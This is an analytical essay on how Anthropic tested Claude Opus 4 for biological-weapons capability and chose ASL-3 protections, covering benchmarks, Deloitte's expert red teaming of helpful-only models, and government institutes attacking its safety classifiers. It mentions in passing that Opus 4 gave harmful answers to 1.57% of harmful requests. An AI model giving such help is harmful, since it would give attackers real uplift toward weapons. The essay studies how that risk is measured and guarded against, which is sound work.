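In the version that Anthropic used, a model must select every true statement in a list and no false ones, with no partial credit. The scores therefore understate what the model knows. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each one correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right less than a quarter of the time. If they improve to 87% per statement, their score nearly doubles. Ho and Berg note that models also find this format harder than ordinary multiple choice or written answers.

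The human experts averaged 22.1%, although they had internet access and answered only questions in their stated areas of expertise. SecureBio had expected them to do better. Each official answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, and the leading models matched that consensus more often than individual experts did. SecureBio's explanation is that the models have learned from the whole field's writing, so asking one is a bit like asking a crowd of specialists. In a few cases, the models consistently disagreed with the official answers, and the team began to wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

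Anthropic set its threshold at the experts' average of 22.1% and showed each model ten worked examples before testing it. Opus 4 scored slightly higher than Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4 scored lower, but all three beat the experts' average. Sonnet 4's result is odd, since it had done better than Sonnet 3.7 on both long tasks. Answering questions about failed experiments and carrying out a long design task are evidently different skills.

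In SecureBio's own tests, earlier models had already outperformed the median expert. The first was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, better than three quarters of the experts. Anthropic had therefore been offering a model well above this threshold under ASL-2 for about seven months before it released Opus 4, though SecureBio had published the expert baseline only in the last of those months.

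### Why passing the test proves so little

Anthropic considered the VCT saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the highest score at the time was 43.8%, by OpenAI's o3, and the test had been reviewed so carefully that it was implausible that errors in it would keep models from scoring much higher.

The disagreement is mostly about what "saturated" means. A test for comparing models is saturated when they all get nearly full marks, and the VCT was a long way from that. But Anthropic was using the VCT to rule models out, and all its new models passed, so the label was correct for that purpose.

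A model probably can't guide a novice through virology work unless it can explain a failed experiment about as well as a virologist can. Even then, it may not be much help, because the novice also has to get materials, do the physical work and notice that something has gone wrong.

A high score on the VCT is weak evidence that a model is dangerous if most harmless models also score high. Suppose, hypothetically, that one new model in five is dangerous, and that all the dangerous models and nine in ten of the harmless ones beat the experts on the test. A model that fails to beat the experts is then certainly harmless, but one that beats them has a 22% chance of being dangerous, up from 20% before the test.

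Opus 4's high VCT score still removed one argument for ASL-2. But the scores of Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 also removed that argument for those models, so the VCT cannot explain why Anthropic gave only Opus 4 the stricter protections.

SecureBio agrees that the test does not measure danger directly. It covers only standard techniques that researchers use every day. One objection is that a person must already know a good deal to run an experiment and describe what went wrong. SecureBio partly accepts this, but replies that tutorials and the same AI models can help a beginner get that far. This is plausible, but the VCT can't confirm it because no beginners take part. Later trials did put novices in a laboratory. There was also a gap between what the models could do and what people did with them. SecureBio asked some of the virologists whether a model that matched them on questions like the test's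 would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model at work.

Others were much more alarmed. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary by people involved in the research, treats VCT scores as a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability. It argues that only a few hundred people have trained in top virology programmes, and that if AI gives hundreds of millions the same skills, the chance of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude. It also objects that companies are starting to set their thresholds so high that real virologists, who could certainly do harm, would count as safe because they score below today's models.

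The complaint about thresholds is a good one. If a virologist who scores 22% has the skills to cause a disaster, there is no reason to wait until a model scores 60% before worrying. But the virologist also has years of laboratory practice, which the VCT does not measure and a model's user may not have. The argument about hundreds of millions of people depends on the uncertain assumption that a model that gives a virologist's answers also passes on a virologist's skill.

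Ho and Berg take a middle position that seems about right. They consider the VCT much more informative than the other public biology tests that companies commonly use, because its questions are so hard and depend on tacit knowledge. They think beating experts on it lends some credibility to the idea that a model could help an amateur, but they are sceptical of inferring uplift from any multiple-choice test. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that judging the risk takes more than knowing how well a model does on a quiz.

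### Scores since then

Models have continued to improve on the VCT, so Ho and Berg were right that it could still distinguish between them. In April 2026, SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which outscored every expert who had taken the test. Of the models SecureBio had examined, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done that before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a slightly higher score for OpenAI's next flagship model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* report still higher results from the companies' own testing.

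| Who took the test | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | xAI |

The last two scores are not quite comparable because xAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers, while GPT-6 Astra refused some questions. Counting those refusals as correct answers raises its score to 63.1%, which OpenAI treats as an upper limit on the model's ability.

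Models that anyone can download have reached a similar level. Reflection AI ran 13 of them on the text-only part of a revised VCT from July 2026, on which experts averaged 21.1%. The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. Reflection AI points out that these scores do not measure whether a model improves anyone's laboratory work.

The companies draw different conclusions from such scores. Anthropic treated 22.1% as the warning line in 2025. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. GPT-6 Astra scored far above that line, and OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, though it acknowledged that laboratory studies might eventually change its view. xAI also treats the VCT as a safety-threshold test, but it reports that Grok 4.6 is below its thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge that is useful for both legitimate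 research and weapons), even though the model scored three times the experts' average, which would count as a warning at Anthropic or OpenAI.

SecureBio has since written harder tests, and the leading models pass those too. World-Class Biology has 96 questions that require knowledge only a handful of specialists have, and models must write out their answers instead of choosing from a list. According to Reflection AI, a score of 14% beats the average PhD-level biologist. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, more than any human expert who had taken the test.

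## What biosecurity experts found by questioning the models

Anthropic also asked specialists to question Claude at length and judge how much it could help an attacker, a process called expert red teaming. They thought Opus 4 was clearly more dangerous than earlier models in some respects. However, Opus 4 did no better than its predecessors on 33 written questions about biological weapons.

### Three days of questioning

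The red-teamers were Deloitte staff with extensive biosecurity experience. They spent three days in long conversations with the models about difficult, specialised problems in developing bacterial and viral weapons. They looked for the steps where Claude could no longer help and the ways its advice would fail. They tested both ordinary and helpful-only versions of the models.

Anthropic set no pass mark for this exercise and asked the experts for a detailed report on whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk of harmful use. Anthropic had to answer nearly the same question itself, so the exercise was more directly relevant than a quiz. But outside readers don't know how large an increase the experts would have considered meaningful, or how many experts took part.

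The red-teamers noted substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in certain parts of the acquisition pathway. Anthropic adds that the model's answers were more accurate and comprehensive in some areas but still poor in other key parts. The red-teamers noted some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm, and considered it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

Anthropic understandably does not name the parts of the pathway where Opus 4 had improved, but the importance of the improvement depends on which they were. Better advice on steps where most attackers would have failed could greatly raise their chance of success, while better advice on steps they could already manage would hardly change it.

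Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 both still made critical errors that "would have prevented real-world success for many actors". Three months earlier, Anthropic had written that Sonnet 3.7's errors would have prevented real-world success, without the words "for many actors". If Anthropic added those words deliberately, they imply that some attackers could have overcome the errors. They may just be looser drafting, since Anthropic also used them for Sonnet 4, which it considered safe enough for ASL-2.

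Several of Anthropic's outside red-teaming partners also reported that Opus 4 "performed qualitatively differently from any model they had previously tested", though an expert who tested it against the next threshold, CBRN-4, saw no overall advance. Anthropic doesn't name these partners or describe the difference, and its separate report on the ASL-3 protections attributes the remark to "some" partners instead of "several". The remark still seems to have influenced the decision to activate ASL-3, because it is one of the two pieces of evidence Anthropic gives for the decision in that report. The other is better results on some proxy tasks.

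Anthropic also mentions "more concerning behavior" by Opus 4 in the expert sessions, which could mean the model knew more or was more willing to help. There is some evidence of both. In Anthropic's automated refusal tests, which covered many kinds of misuse, the ordinary version of Opus 4 gave harmful answers to 1.57% of harmful requests, compared with 1.04% for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed the rise partly to Opus 4's greater ability on biological tasks. CBRN-3 is about ability, so greater willingness alone would not have been a reason for ASL-3.

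### The 33 knowledge questions

Deloitte staff wrote the 33 questions, which cover specific steps toward a biological weapon. In the summer of 2024, three groups answered them to provide a baseline: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with degrees in a relevant field, and experts with relevant PhDs. Outside experts graded the models' answers by hand, using a separate rubric for each question.

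Anthropic treated the model as a stand-in for a novice with AI help, assuming that such a person could use whatever the model wrote. It set the threshold at matching or beating the experts on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27 of the 33. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the experts on 17. Anthropic reports a score of 18 for both Sonnet 3.7 and the October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

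Anthropic called the new scores "well below the threshold of concern", which is true of the threshold it chose. But a model exactly as good as a typical expert would beat the experts' average on about half the questions, doing better on some topics and worse on others. Seventeen out of 33 is about half, so if "expert performance" means the experts' average, both Claude 4 models were roughly level with people who had PhDs in the field. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic treated reaching the experts' average as the warning threshold, and by that standard both models would have been at or near the threshold here too.

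Stein-Perlman also called this threshold absurd in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. A reasonable defence is that an attacker has to get through every step, so a model that beats experts on half the questions and fails badly on the rest would leave a novice stuck. That makes 27 a sensible threshold for showing that a model is dangerous. It is much less sensible to treat any model below 27 as safe, because a novice could fill some of the gaps from textbooks or the internet.

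Anthropic's threshold includes questions on which the model matches the experts, while the published scores include only those on which it did better. Some of the other 16 questions may have been ties, so the published score may understate how close Opus 4 came to the threshold. Opus 4 would have needed ten ties to reach 27, which seems unlikely.

### Why Anthropic distrusted the grading

Anthropic had little confidence in the test, which it considers to have "low scoring reliability due to human grading". The answers are free text, and two competent graders can disagree about whether a model's answer is better than an expert's, particularly when the answers are close in quality.

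Small differences in these scores mean little. Anthropic reported Sonnet 3.7's score as 17 in February and 18 in May without explaining the change. It may have regraded the answers or corrected a mistake. The change is as large as the apparent decline from Sonnet 3.7 to the Claude 4 models, and there is no decline if the February score is used.

The test had only 33 questions, too few for a precise result even with perfect grading. If they are treated as a random sample of all the questions Deloitte might have asked, the 95% margin of error on a score of 17 is about six questions in either direction, giving a range of 11 to 23. That whole range is below 27, but it is wide enough that Opus 4 could have been moderately better than Sonnet 3.7.

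*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* uses these questions as its main example of a private test that readers cannot interpret. Anthropic published no sample question, so it is unclear whether the models had to recall facts or reason through a plan, and how much technical detail the graders wanted. The researchers suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, as OpenAI had done for an earlier test. Their checklist for developers also includes describing the graders and reporting how often they agreed. Anthropic warns that the grading was unreliable but doesn't report how often the graders agreed, so readers can't tell how unreliable it was.

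### Why the experts saw a jump and the questions did not

The most likely explanation is that a conversation tests different abilities than a written test does. A red-teamer can ask follow-up questions, point out a problem and see whether Claude fixes it, whereas a written question gets one answer. Opus 4's clearest gains were in using tools and carrying out long tasks. When Sonnet 3.7 took the test, the graders noticed that extended thinking often did not improve its answers, which would be expected if the questions mostly tested recall. A model with better reasoning but roughly the same factual knowledge could then impress a red-teamer without scoring higher on the test.

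The scoring may also have hidden some progress. Each question counts only if the model's answer is better than the experts', so the score doesn't change when an answer goes from slightly better than theirs to far better, or from useless to nearly as good. The second kind of improvement could matter a lot to a novice. Because the 33 questions cover the whole pathway, a large gain in two or three areas might have moved the total by only a few points, well within the margin of error.

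The red-teamers may also have overestimated Opus 4. Anthropic doesn't say whether they knew which model they were questioning, and it had announced in February that its next model might well need ASL-3, so they may have expected a jump. More fluent answers can also make a model seem more expert than it is. But Deloitte's staff considered Sonnet 4, which was just as new, to be about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, so they weren't simply impressed by novelty. This is weaker evidence against overestimation if they knew that Opus 4 was the flagship.

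On balance, the red team's judgement deserves more weight than the 33-question test. It agrees with the uplift trial and the long virology tasks, and the test was too crude to contradict it. Under Anthropic's rule, a middling score on a test the company itself distrusted could not decide the model's designation once experts had reported a substantial increase in risk.

### How independent the evidence was

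Only a small number of people can check what the red-teamers saw, because Anthropic has published a few sentences about their findings but not their reports, the scenarios they tried or any of the conversations. Anthropic does at least name the firm and describe its staff's background. Ho and Berg noted that OpenAI did not specify whether the people who red-teamed the biological safeguards of o3 and o4-mini were experts.

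Deloitte's name also appears in much of the other evidence.

| Evidence on Opus 4 | Outside partners | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | Deloitte graded the plans | Average scores, but not the rubric |
| Expert red teaming | Deloitte questioned the models | A short summary |
| Long virology tasks | Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science helped develop them | Scores |
| Knowledge questions | Deloitte wrote them, and unnamed outside experts graded the answers | The number on which each model beat the experts |
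| Virology Capabilities Test | SecureBio led the work on it | Scores, the method and the human baseline |
| Government tests | The US and UK institutes | The areas tested |

Deloitte and SecureBio also advised Anthropic on which routes to a weapon to worry about. The same people may therefore have helped decide which steps were hard, written tests of those steps and judged the results. If they were wrong about a step, several tests could be wrong in the same way. Suppose each of three tests has a 20% chance of making a harmless model look dangerous. The chance that all three do so is less than 1% if the tests are independent, but could be as high as 20% if they share one mistaken assumption. The agreement between the red team and the uplift trial is therefore weaker confirmation than if different firms had done the work.

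None of this suggests that Deloitte acted in bad faith. Few people are qualified to judge a bioweapon plan, and Anthropic has good reason to limit such work to a handful of trusted partners. Deloitte's own 33 questions also showed no jump, which counts against the firm's work being slanted towards alarm. But outsiders cannot test the red team's verdict. The Virology Capabilities Test is the only test in the table that they can examine properly, and every recent Claude model had passed it.

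Ho and Berg argue that AI companies have an incentive to test too little or to understate biological risk, because safeguards create friction, and that third-party evaluations may deserve more trust. This incentive is a greater concern for Sonnet 4, where the red team's favourable verdict also suited Anthropic, than for Opus 4, where Anthropic reported an inconvenient result.

Anthropic still depends heavily on human-intensive evaluations of this kind. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an outside assessment of the company's decision on a much later model, raises that dependence as an issue.

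### The government tests

The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute were the best candidates for an independent check. They ran separate tests of Opus 4 before its release, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as hacking and autonomy. Anthropic also said it would give them a "minimally redacted" copy of its capability report, which would let them examine its reasoning in far more detail than the public can.

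US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the institutes' joint tests of an earlier Claude model, released in October 2024. The accompanying technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes their methods and results in four areas, including biological capabilities. Opus 4 was a more important case because Anthropic's decision depended on biology. But when Ho and Berg checked three weeks after Opus 4's release, the institutes' public evaluations covered only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and a group of unnamed models from 2024.

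Later publications about Opus 4 covered other topics. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the two bodies (the American one had by then become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) attacked the classifiers that protect Opus 4 and found a range of weaknesses, which Anthropic used to strengthen the classifiers. The testers had helpful-only models, which Anthropic says made it possible to benchmark capabilities, but Anthropic reports no biology results.

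CAISI also used Opus 4 as one of four American reference models in a 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation used 19 benchmarks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The benchmarks named in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* cover software engineering, general knowledge, mathematics and resistance to hijacking, and none of them tests bioweapons capability.

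## The tests that showed little change, and why ASL-4 was ruled out

Anthropic could release Opus 4 under ASL-3 only if the model did not need ASL-4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a follow-up assessment, using the same procedure as the first, to show that a model with ASL-3 protections is far enough below the next set of thresholds. In biology, Anthropic had to show that Opus 4 was well below CBRN-4, the threshold at which a model could substantially help moderately resourced states with their weapons work.

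If Anthropic had failed to rule out CBRN-4, it would have had to write the ASL-4 Standard and meet it before releasing Opus 4. Anthropic had promised to describe the protections for each threshold before deploying a model that reached it, but it had not yet written that standard, which Lovely criticised in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The ASL-3 security measures also relied on ruling out CBRN-4. They don't cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, because further testing should confirm that the model would not make those programmes much more dangerous. If that was wrong, Anthropic had not secured the model against the attackers who could do the most with it.

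Anthropic had little time to prepare, because it added CBRN-4 to its policy on 31 March 2025, less than two months before the release. The February system card for Sonnet 3.7 lists no biology test for ASL-4. For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic used three: a set of creative biology questions, six computational tasks and another round of expert red teaming.

Opus 4 did about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on all three tests. Anthropic needed this result to rule out ASL-4, whereas a flat score on a CBRN-3 test could not offset the increases on other tests.

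### Ordinary laboratory skills

The results were also mixed on LAB-Bench, which Anthropic used as an ASL-3 test. LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice test of biology research skills from the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic chose the four parts it considered most relevant to expert-level skill: reading scientific figures, understanding laboratory protocols, working with DNA sequences, and planning molecular cloning (the routine work of joining and copying pieces of DNA). It set the threshold at human level on all four.

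Opus 4 reached or exceeded human level on three parts of the test but fell well short on reading figures. Sonnet 4 came close to human level on the same three parts. As a result, neither model reached the threshold.

This is weak reassurance, because under the all-four rule a single weak skill keeps a model below the threshold. Users can also partly make up for a model's poor figure reading, since someone with a science degree can often describe a graph to it. As with the 33 knowledge questions, missing such a strict threshold is weaker evidence that a model is safe than passing it would be that the model is dangerous.

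In February, Anthropic called LAB-Bench saturated and no longer a valid rule-out evaluation. In May, it reported new scores against the same threshold without mentioning this. Calling the test saturated is a little odd, because Sonnet 4 beat Sonnet 3.7 on three parts and was still only nearing human level. Anthropic may have based this on the trend in scores. Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI shows that models were mostly below expert level on public biology tests of this kind in early 2023 and rapidly approached perfect scores on most of them.

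Anthropic also ran LAB-Bench without search or bioinformatics tools, which a real attacker would have. In *LABBench2*, a harder successor to the test, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) found that tools substantially raised newer models' scores on sequence and cloning tasks, so the May scores may understate what Opus 4 could do with ordinary software. But a model that reached human level on the original LAB-Bench was still far from human level at research. The same researchers found that accuracy fell by between 26% and 46% when they replaced multiple choice with open answers and made models work from files or find sources themselves.

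Figure reading was still the exception in November 2025, when Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a tool for cropping images. The model scored 69%, higher than any earlier Claude model but still below the human baseline.

On SecureBio's test concerning the screening of DNA orders, no model completed the whole task.

### Creative biology

SecureBio also wrote the creative biology questions, which require the unusual knowledge needed to engineer harmless organisms in inventive ways. Anthropic uses them as a weak proxy for the ability to invent new biological weapons, because testing that ability directly could produce dangerous information. A model that does badly is probably no help with creative weapons work, but nobody knows what score would be worrying.

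The test had no human baseline either. SecureBio's researchers guessed that experts would score about 10%, and biology PhDs later scored 14% on a subset of the questions. Every Claude model Anthropic tested scored far above that. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic had treated beating the experts as the warning sign, but here it compared the new models with Sonnet 3.7 and counted a similar score as weak evidence that they were below CBRN-4.

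Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37 ± 0.08 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41 ± 0.1. Anthropic concluded that there was weak evidence against a strong increase in ability, which is about as strong a conclusion as these results support. If the ± values are 95% margins and the errors are independent, Opus 4's true average could be anywhere from 0.09 below Sonnet 3.7's to 0.17 above it. Anthropic later described a rise of 0.08 on these questions as substantial, so the test could have missed an improvement about twice that size. Comparing the models question by question would have been more sensitive, but Anthropic published only the averages.

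### The average or the best of 30

The models' answers varied a lot between attempts. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 attempts at each question, Opus 4 scored 0.81 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.74. Anthropic considered the average the fairer measure because the answers are hard to check, so an attacker would not know which of the 30 was right.

That is a good argument, but it applies at least as well to the long virology tasks, on which Anthropic reported the best of five attempts. Anthropic therefore scored more cautiously for CBRN-3 than for CBRN-4.

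If anything, it should have been the other way round. CBRN-4 concerns state programmes, whose expert teams could discard many of the bad answers by reading them and test some of the rest in a laboratory. For these teams, the useful figure is probably between 0.45 and 0.81. Still, the average was the only score that Anthropic could compare across all three models, because it did not publish a best-of-30 score for Sonnet 3.7.

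Opus 4's best-of-30 score of 0.81 also means that it never got some questions fully right in 30 attempts. If answers are simply right or wrong, that was about one question in five. If the model had a 45% chance on every question, it would almost certainly have got each one right at least once, and its best-of-30 score would have been close to 1.

### Comparing each model with the last

Anthropic warned that this way of judging the test can have a "frog-boiling effect". If each new model passes by scoring about the same as the one before, a series of small increases would pass every time, even if together they carried the models over an important threshold. Anthropic therefore did not count the test as strong evidence for ruling out ASL-4.

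Later scores show that the worry was justified. Anthropic had published scores for models up to Opus 4.5 by November 2025, and it added Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

| Who answered | Average score on creative biology |
|---|---|
| Biology PhDs (subset of questions) | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |
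| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 |

No Opus model scored more than 0.08 above the one before it. If the later scores are as uncertain as those from May, each of those increases could be due to chance. The total rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6 is 0.19, which is too large to dismiss as chance. Part of it may come from a change in reporting, because Anthropic gave the highest score of any snapshot for Opus 4.5. Comparing every model with a fixed point, such as the PhDs' 14%, would show the total rise as well as each step, but Anthropic would then need to decide what margin above the PhDs is too large.

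### The computational tasks

Anthropic developed six computational biology tasks with Faculty.ai, an AI company. Each required Claude to complete several steps of analysis or design related to pathogens, using specialist software and large databases. Graders gave partial credit on a continuous scale. Faculty.ai helped set a lower and an upper threshold for each task, and a score below the lower threshold counted towards ruling out the ability being tested. Staff from both companies also read the transcripts, which helps show whether a low score was due to the model or the software around it.

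Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 all scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of the six tasks. Half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models scored above the threshold on task 2, as did a substantial number on task 4.

While running the tests, Anthropic discovered that some answers had leaked. A model could score very high by finding the result in published literature or remembering it from training, without doing the analysis. This defeats the purpose, because the tasks are meant to show whether a model could work on new pathogens, for which there is nothing to look up.

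Leaks can only raise scores, so they make the four low results more convincing and the two high results hard to interpret. Anthropic describes the leakage as small and does not identify the tasks it affected, so it is unclear whether leakage could account for half the outputs on task 2. Without a rerun on clean questions, those two tasks could not help rule anything out.

Anthropic concluded that both Claude 4 models were still "substantially far away" from speeding up this kind of work. The four failures out of six are less reassuring for CBRN-4 than they would have been for CBRN-3. A novice would be stuck at each of those four steps, but a state programme already employs people who can do them, and a model that was good at only the other two might still save them time.

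The margin had disappeared by February 2026, when Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was its first model to pass the lower threshold on all six tasks. The tasks could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached CBRN-4, but the result does not mean that it had.

### One expert for two days

For the ASL-4 red teaming, Anthropic asked one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity to spend two days questioning several helpful-only snapshots about devising biological weapons. Like Deloitte's red teaming, the test had no pass mark. The expert had to judge whether the model would meaningfully help other experts develop new biological threats.

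The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable overall as a helpful-only version of Sonnet 3.7, and was unlikely to help experts enough to cause substantial concern. Anthropic reasoned that Sonnet 3.7 was a long way from the ASL-4 threshold, so Opus 4 must be too.

Unlike the other two tests, this one gave direct evidence about roughly the right question. But it lasted only two days and relied on one person, who could not know every field that a weapons programme draws on. Anthropic did much more of this testing on later models. For example, over a dozen specialists, including virologists and immunologists, questioned Opus 4.6.

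The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is another weakness. The creative biology result also depends on it, and Anthropic published no ASL-4 biology tests when it released Sonnet 3.7. If that model was closer to CBRN-4 than Anthropic believed, both results would have been misleading in the same direction.

### How strong the case was

Anthropic wrote that it could "confidently rule out ASL-4 capabilities" for Opus 4. It was probably right about the model, but the published tests do not justify that much confidence.

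The main problem is the threat model, Anthropic's account of who would misuse the model and how. Anthropic called its work on the ASL-4 threat model preliminary and expected that it might revise which threats mattered most. But its policy requires a compelling case that it has identified the most likely and most serious threats, and the follow-up assessment has to meet the same requirement. A preliminary account seems unlikely to meet it. In November, Anthropic admitted that it had a limited understanding of the attackers, the abilities that matter to them and the resulting risk, partly because the relevant information is restricted. Its understanding was probably no better in May. By November it was also less sure about Opus 4.5 than it had been about Opus 4, and found the CBRN-4 rule-out "less clear" than it would have liked.

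The best argument for ruling out ASL-4 is that the CBRN-4 threshold is very high. Anthropic later described it as requiring a model to bring a second-tier state bioweapons programme up to first-tier standard. To do that, a model would probably have to be reliably right where the programme's own experts are wrong. Opus 4 beat PhD-level experts on only about half of Deloitte's 33 questions, and Deloitte's red-teamers could still catch it making critical errors. A model with those faults might save an expert team some time without greatly expanding what the team could achieve.

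Anthropic's trial with PhD-level experts, which it did not report in May, is better evidence for the decision not to require ASL-4 than any of the three ASL-4 tests. The experts' protocols still averaged more than eight critical failures when they used Opus 4, and Anthropic says even one would probably make a protocol unworkable.

The trial also suggests that the May tests had missed some progress. Uplift was 1.82× with Opus 4, compared with 1.32× with Sonnet 3.7, although the red-teamer had seen no overall advance. Opus 4's uplift was 9% below the 2× that Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign for CBRN-4. In the trial with novices, its uplift was about as close to the 2.8× line for ASL-3, falling short by 10%, and Anthropic decided that this was too close to rule out ASL-3. The two results are not equivalent, since Anthropic described the 2× line as highly conservative and the experts' critical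 failures were nearly twice the warning level.

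## Why Anthropic called the designation precautionary

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3 without deciding whether the model needed those protections. In the system card of 22 May 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined that Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would show the model had crossed it. It called the step "precautionary" and "provisional". In its announcement, Anthropic promised to keep evaluating the model and said it might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic could return to ASL-2.

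The designation was precautionary in the sense that Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections before it was sure Opus 4 needed them. But its policy still required the protections, because by May Anthropic could not release Opus 4 under ASL-2 with the evidence it had.

### Why the tests gave no verdict

Almost every biology test produced something that counted against ruling CBRN-3 out and something that counted against confirming it.

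| Test of Opus 4 | Against ruling CBRN-3 out | Against confirming it |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.53×, close to the 2.8× line | Still below the line, and every plan had critical failures |
| Expert red teaming | Substantially more risk in parts of the pathway | Poor answers in other key parts |
| Long virology tasks | Both scores above the 50% line | Only one score above the 80% line |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Better than the average expert | Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts |
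| 33 knowledge questions | Better than experts on about half | No gain on earlier models, and far from the threshold of 27 |
| LAB-Bench | Human level on three of four parts | Well below human level on reading figures |

Anthropic does not rank these results. Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the company mostly doesn't explain which of its biology tests are "load-bearing", meaning the ones the decision depends on.

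The published documents suggest how Anthropic reasoned. Its policy requires a margin below the ASL-3 threshold. When it cleared Sonnet 3.7 in February, it warned that its next model might well need ASL-3, so it evidently did not think Sonnet 3.7 was very far below the threshold. It then found "clearly superior performance" by Opus 4 on key tests. If Sonnet 3.7 had only a modest margin and Opus 4 was much closer to the threshold, Anthropic could not show that the remaining margin was enough. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how far below the threshold Sonnet 3.7 was, and Anthropic has not published a figure.

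The flat score on the knowledge questions was not enough to justify ASL-2, because a model that outscores experts on half of them does not clearly lack the necessary skills.

The critical failures are the best evidence against a confirmation, because CBRN-3 is about help with a real weapon and no participant produced a plan that would have worked. The modest uplift is weaker evidence, because scores probably could not reach the trial's 5× line. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a review of the release, includes a reply in which Anthropic's side admits that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out", which implies that scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's side adds that the company measures uplift in many ways.

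The failure to rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4 was also partly a result of how Anthropic spent its testing time. According to the system card, Anthropic focused on ruling out ASL-4 for both models and ASL-3 for Sonnet 4, but not ASL-3 for Opus 4. It already planned to use the stricter protections for Opus 4, so it had little reason to spend weeks proving them unnecessary.

### Whether Anthropic had a choice

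In its announcement, Anthropic says it "proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, and that its policy allows it to "err on the side of caution" by applying a higher standard than it is sure a model needs. In its report on the new protections, Anthropic says it had not determined whether the model required them.

The timing supports this account, because Anthropic planned the protections before it had the final results for Opus 4. In October 2024, it published a non-binding outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards, including real-time classifiers and tiered access for trusted users. After releasing Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it decided to put the protections on its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It then offered outside researchers rewards for breaking the new classifiers, which it had temporarily attached to Sonnet 3.7. In May,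 while Anthropic was finishing the measures, Kaplan told Perrigo, "We're trying to be proactively prepared."

Anthropic's policy supports the opposite account, that the upgrade was required. Anthropic must upgrade to ASL-3 whenever it cannot show that a model is far enough below the threshold. The policy's glossary likewise defines ASL-3 as the safeguards required "when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". Both passages apply whether or not the model has actually crossed the threshold. Anthropic restates the rule in its announcement, where it says it is "required to implement" the higher standard in such cases, in the paragraph directly before the one that contains "proactively decided".

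In the system card, Anthropic opens its chapter on these tests with the line "RSP safeguards required for Claude Opus 4: ASL-3 Standard". But in another document published the same day, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet know whether ASL-3 was required.

Footnote 9 of the policy probably gives Anthropic discretion over whether the evidence is satisfactory, but not over whether to upgrade once it decides the evidence is not. The footnote is still the best textual support for calling the upgrade voluntary. In it, Anthropic foresees a long period in which it cannot rule out the risk "to our satisfaction", and "thus choose[s] to implement" the safeguards. "Choose" suggests discretion, but the footnote is attached to the sentence that commits Anthropic to act as though the model had crossed the threshold, and it would be strange for a footnote to cancel the rule it explains.

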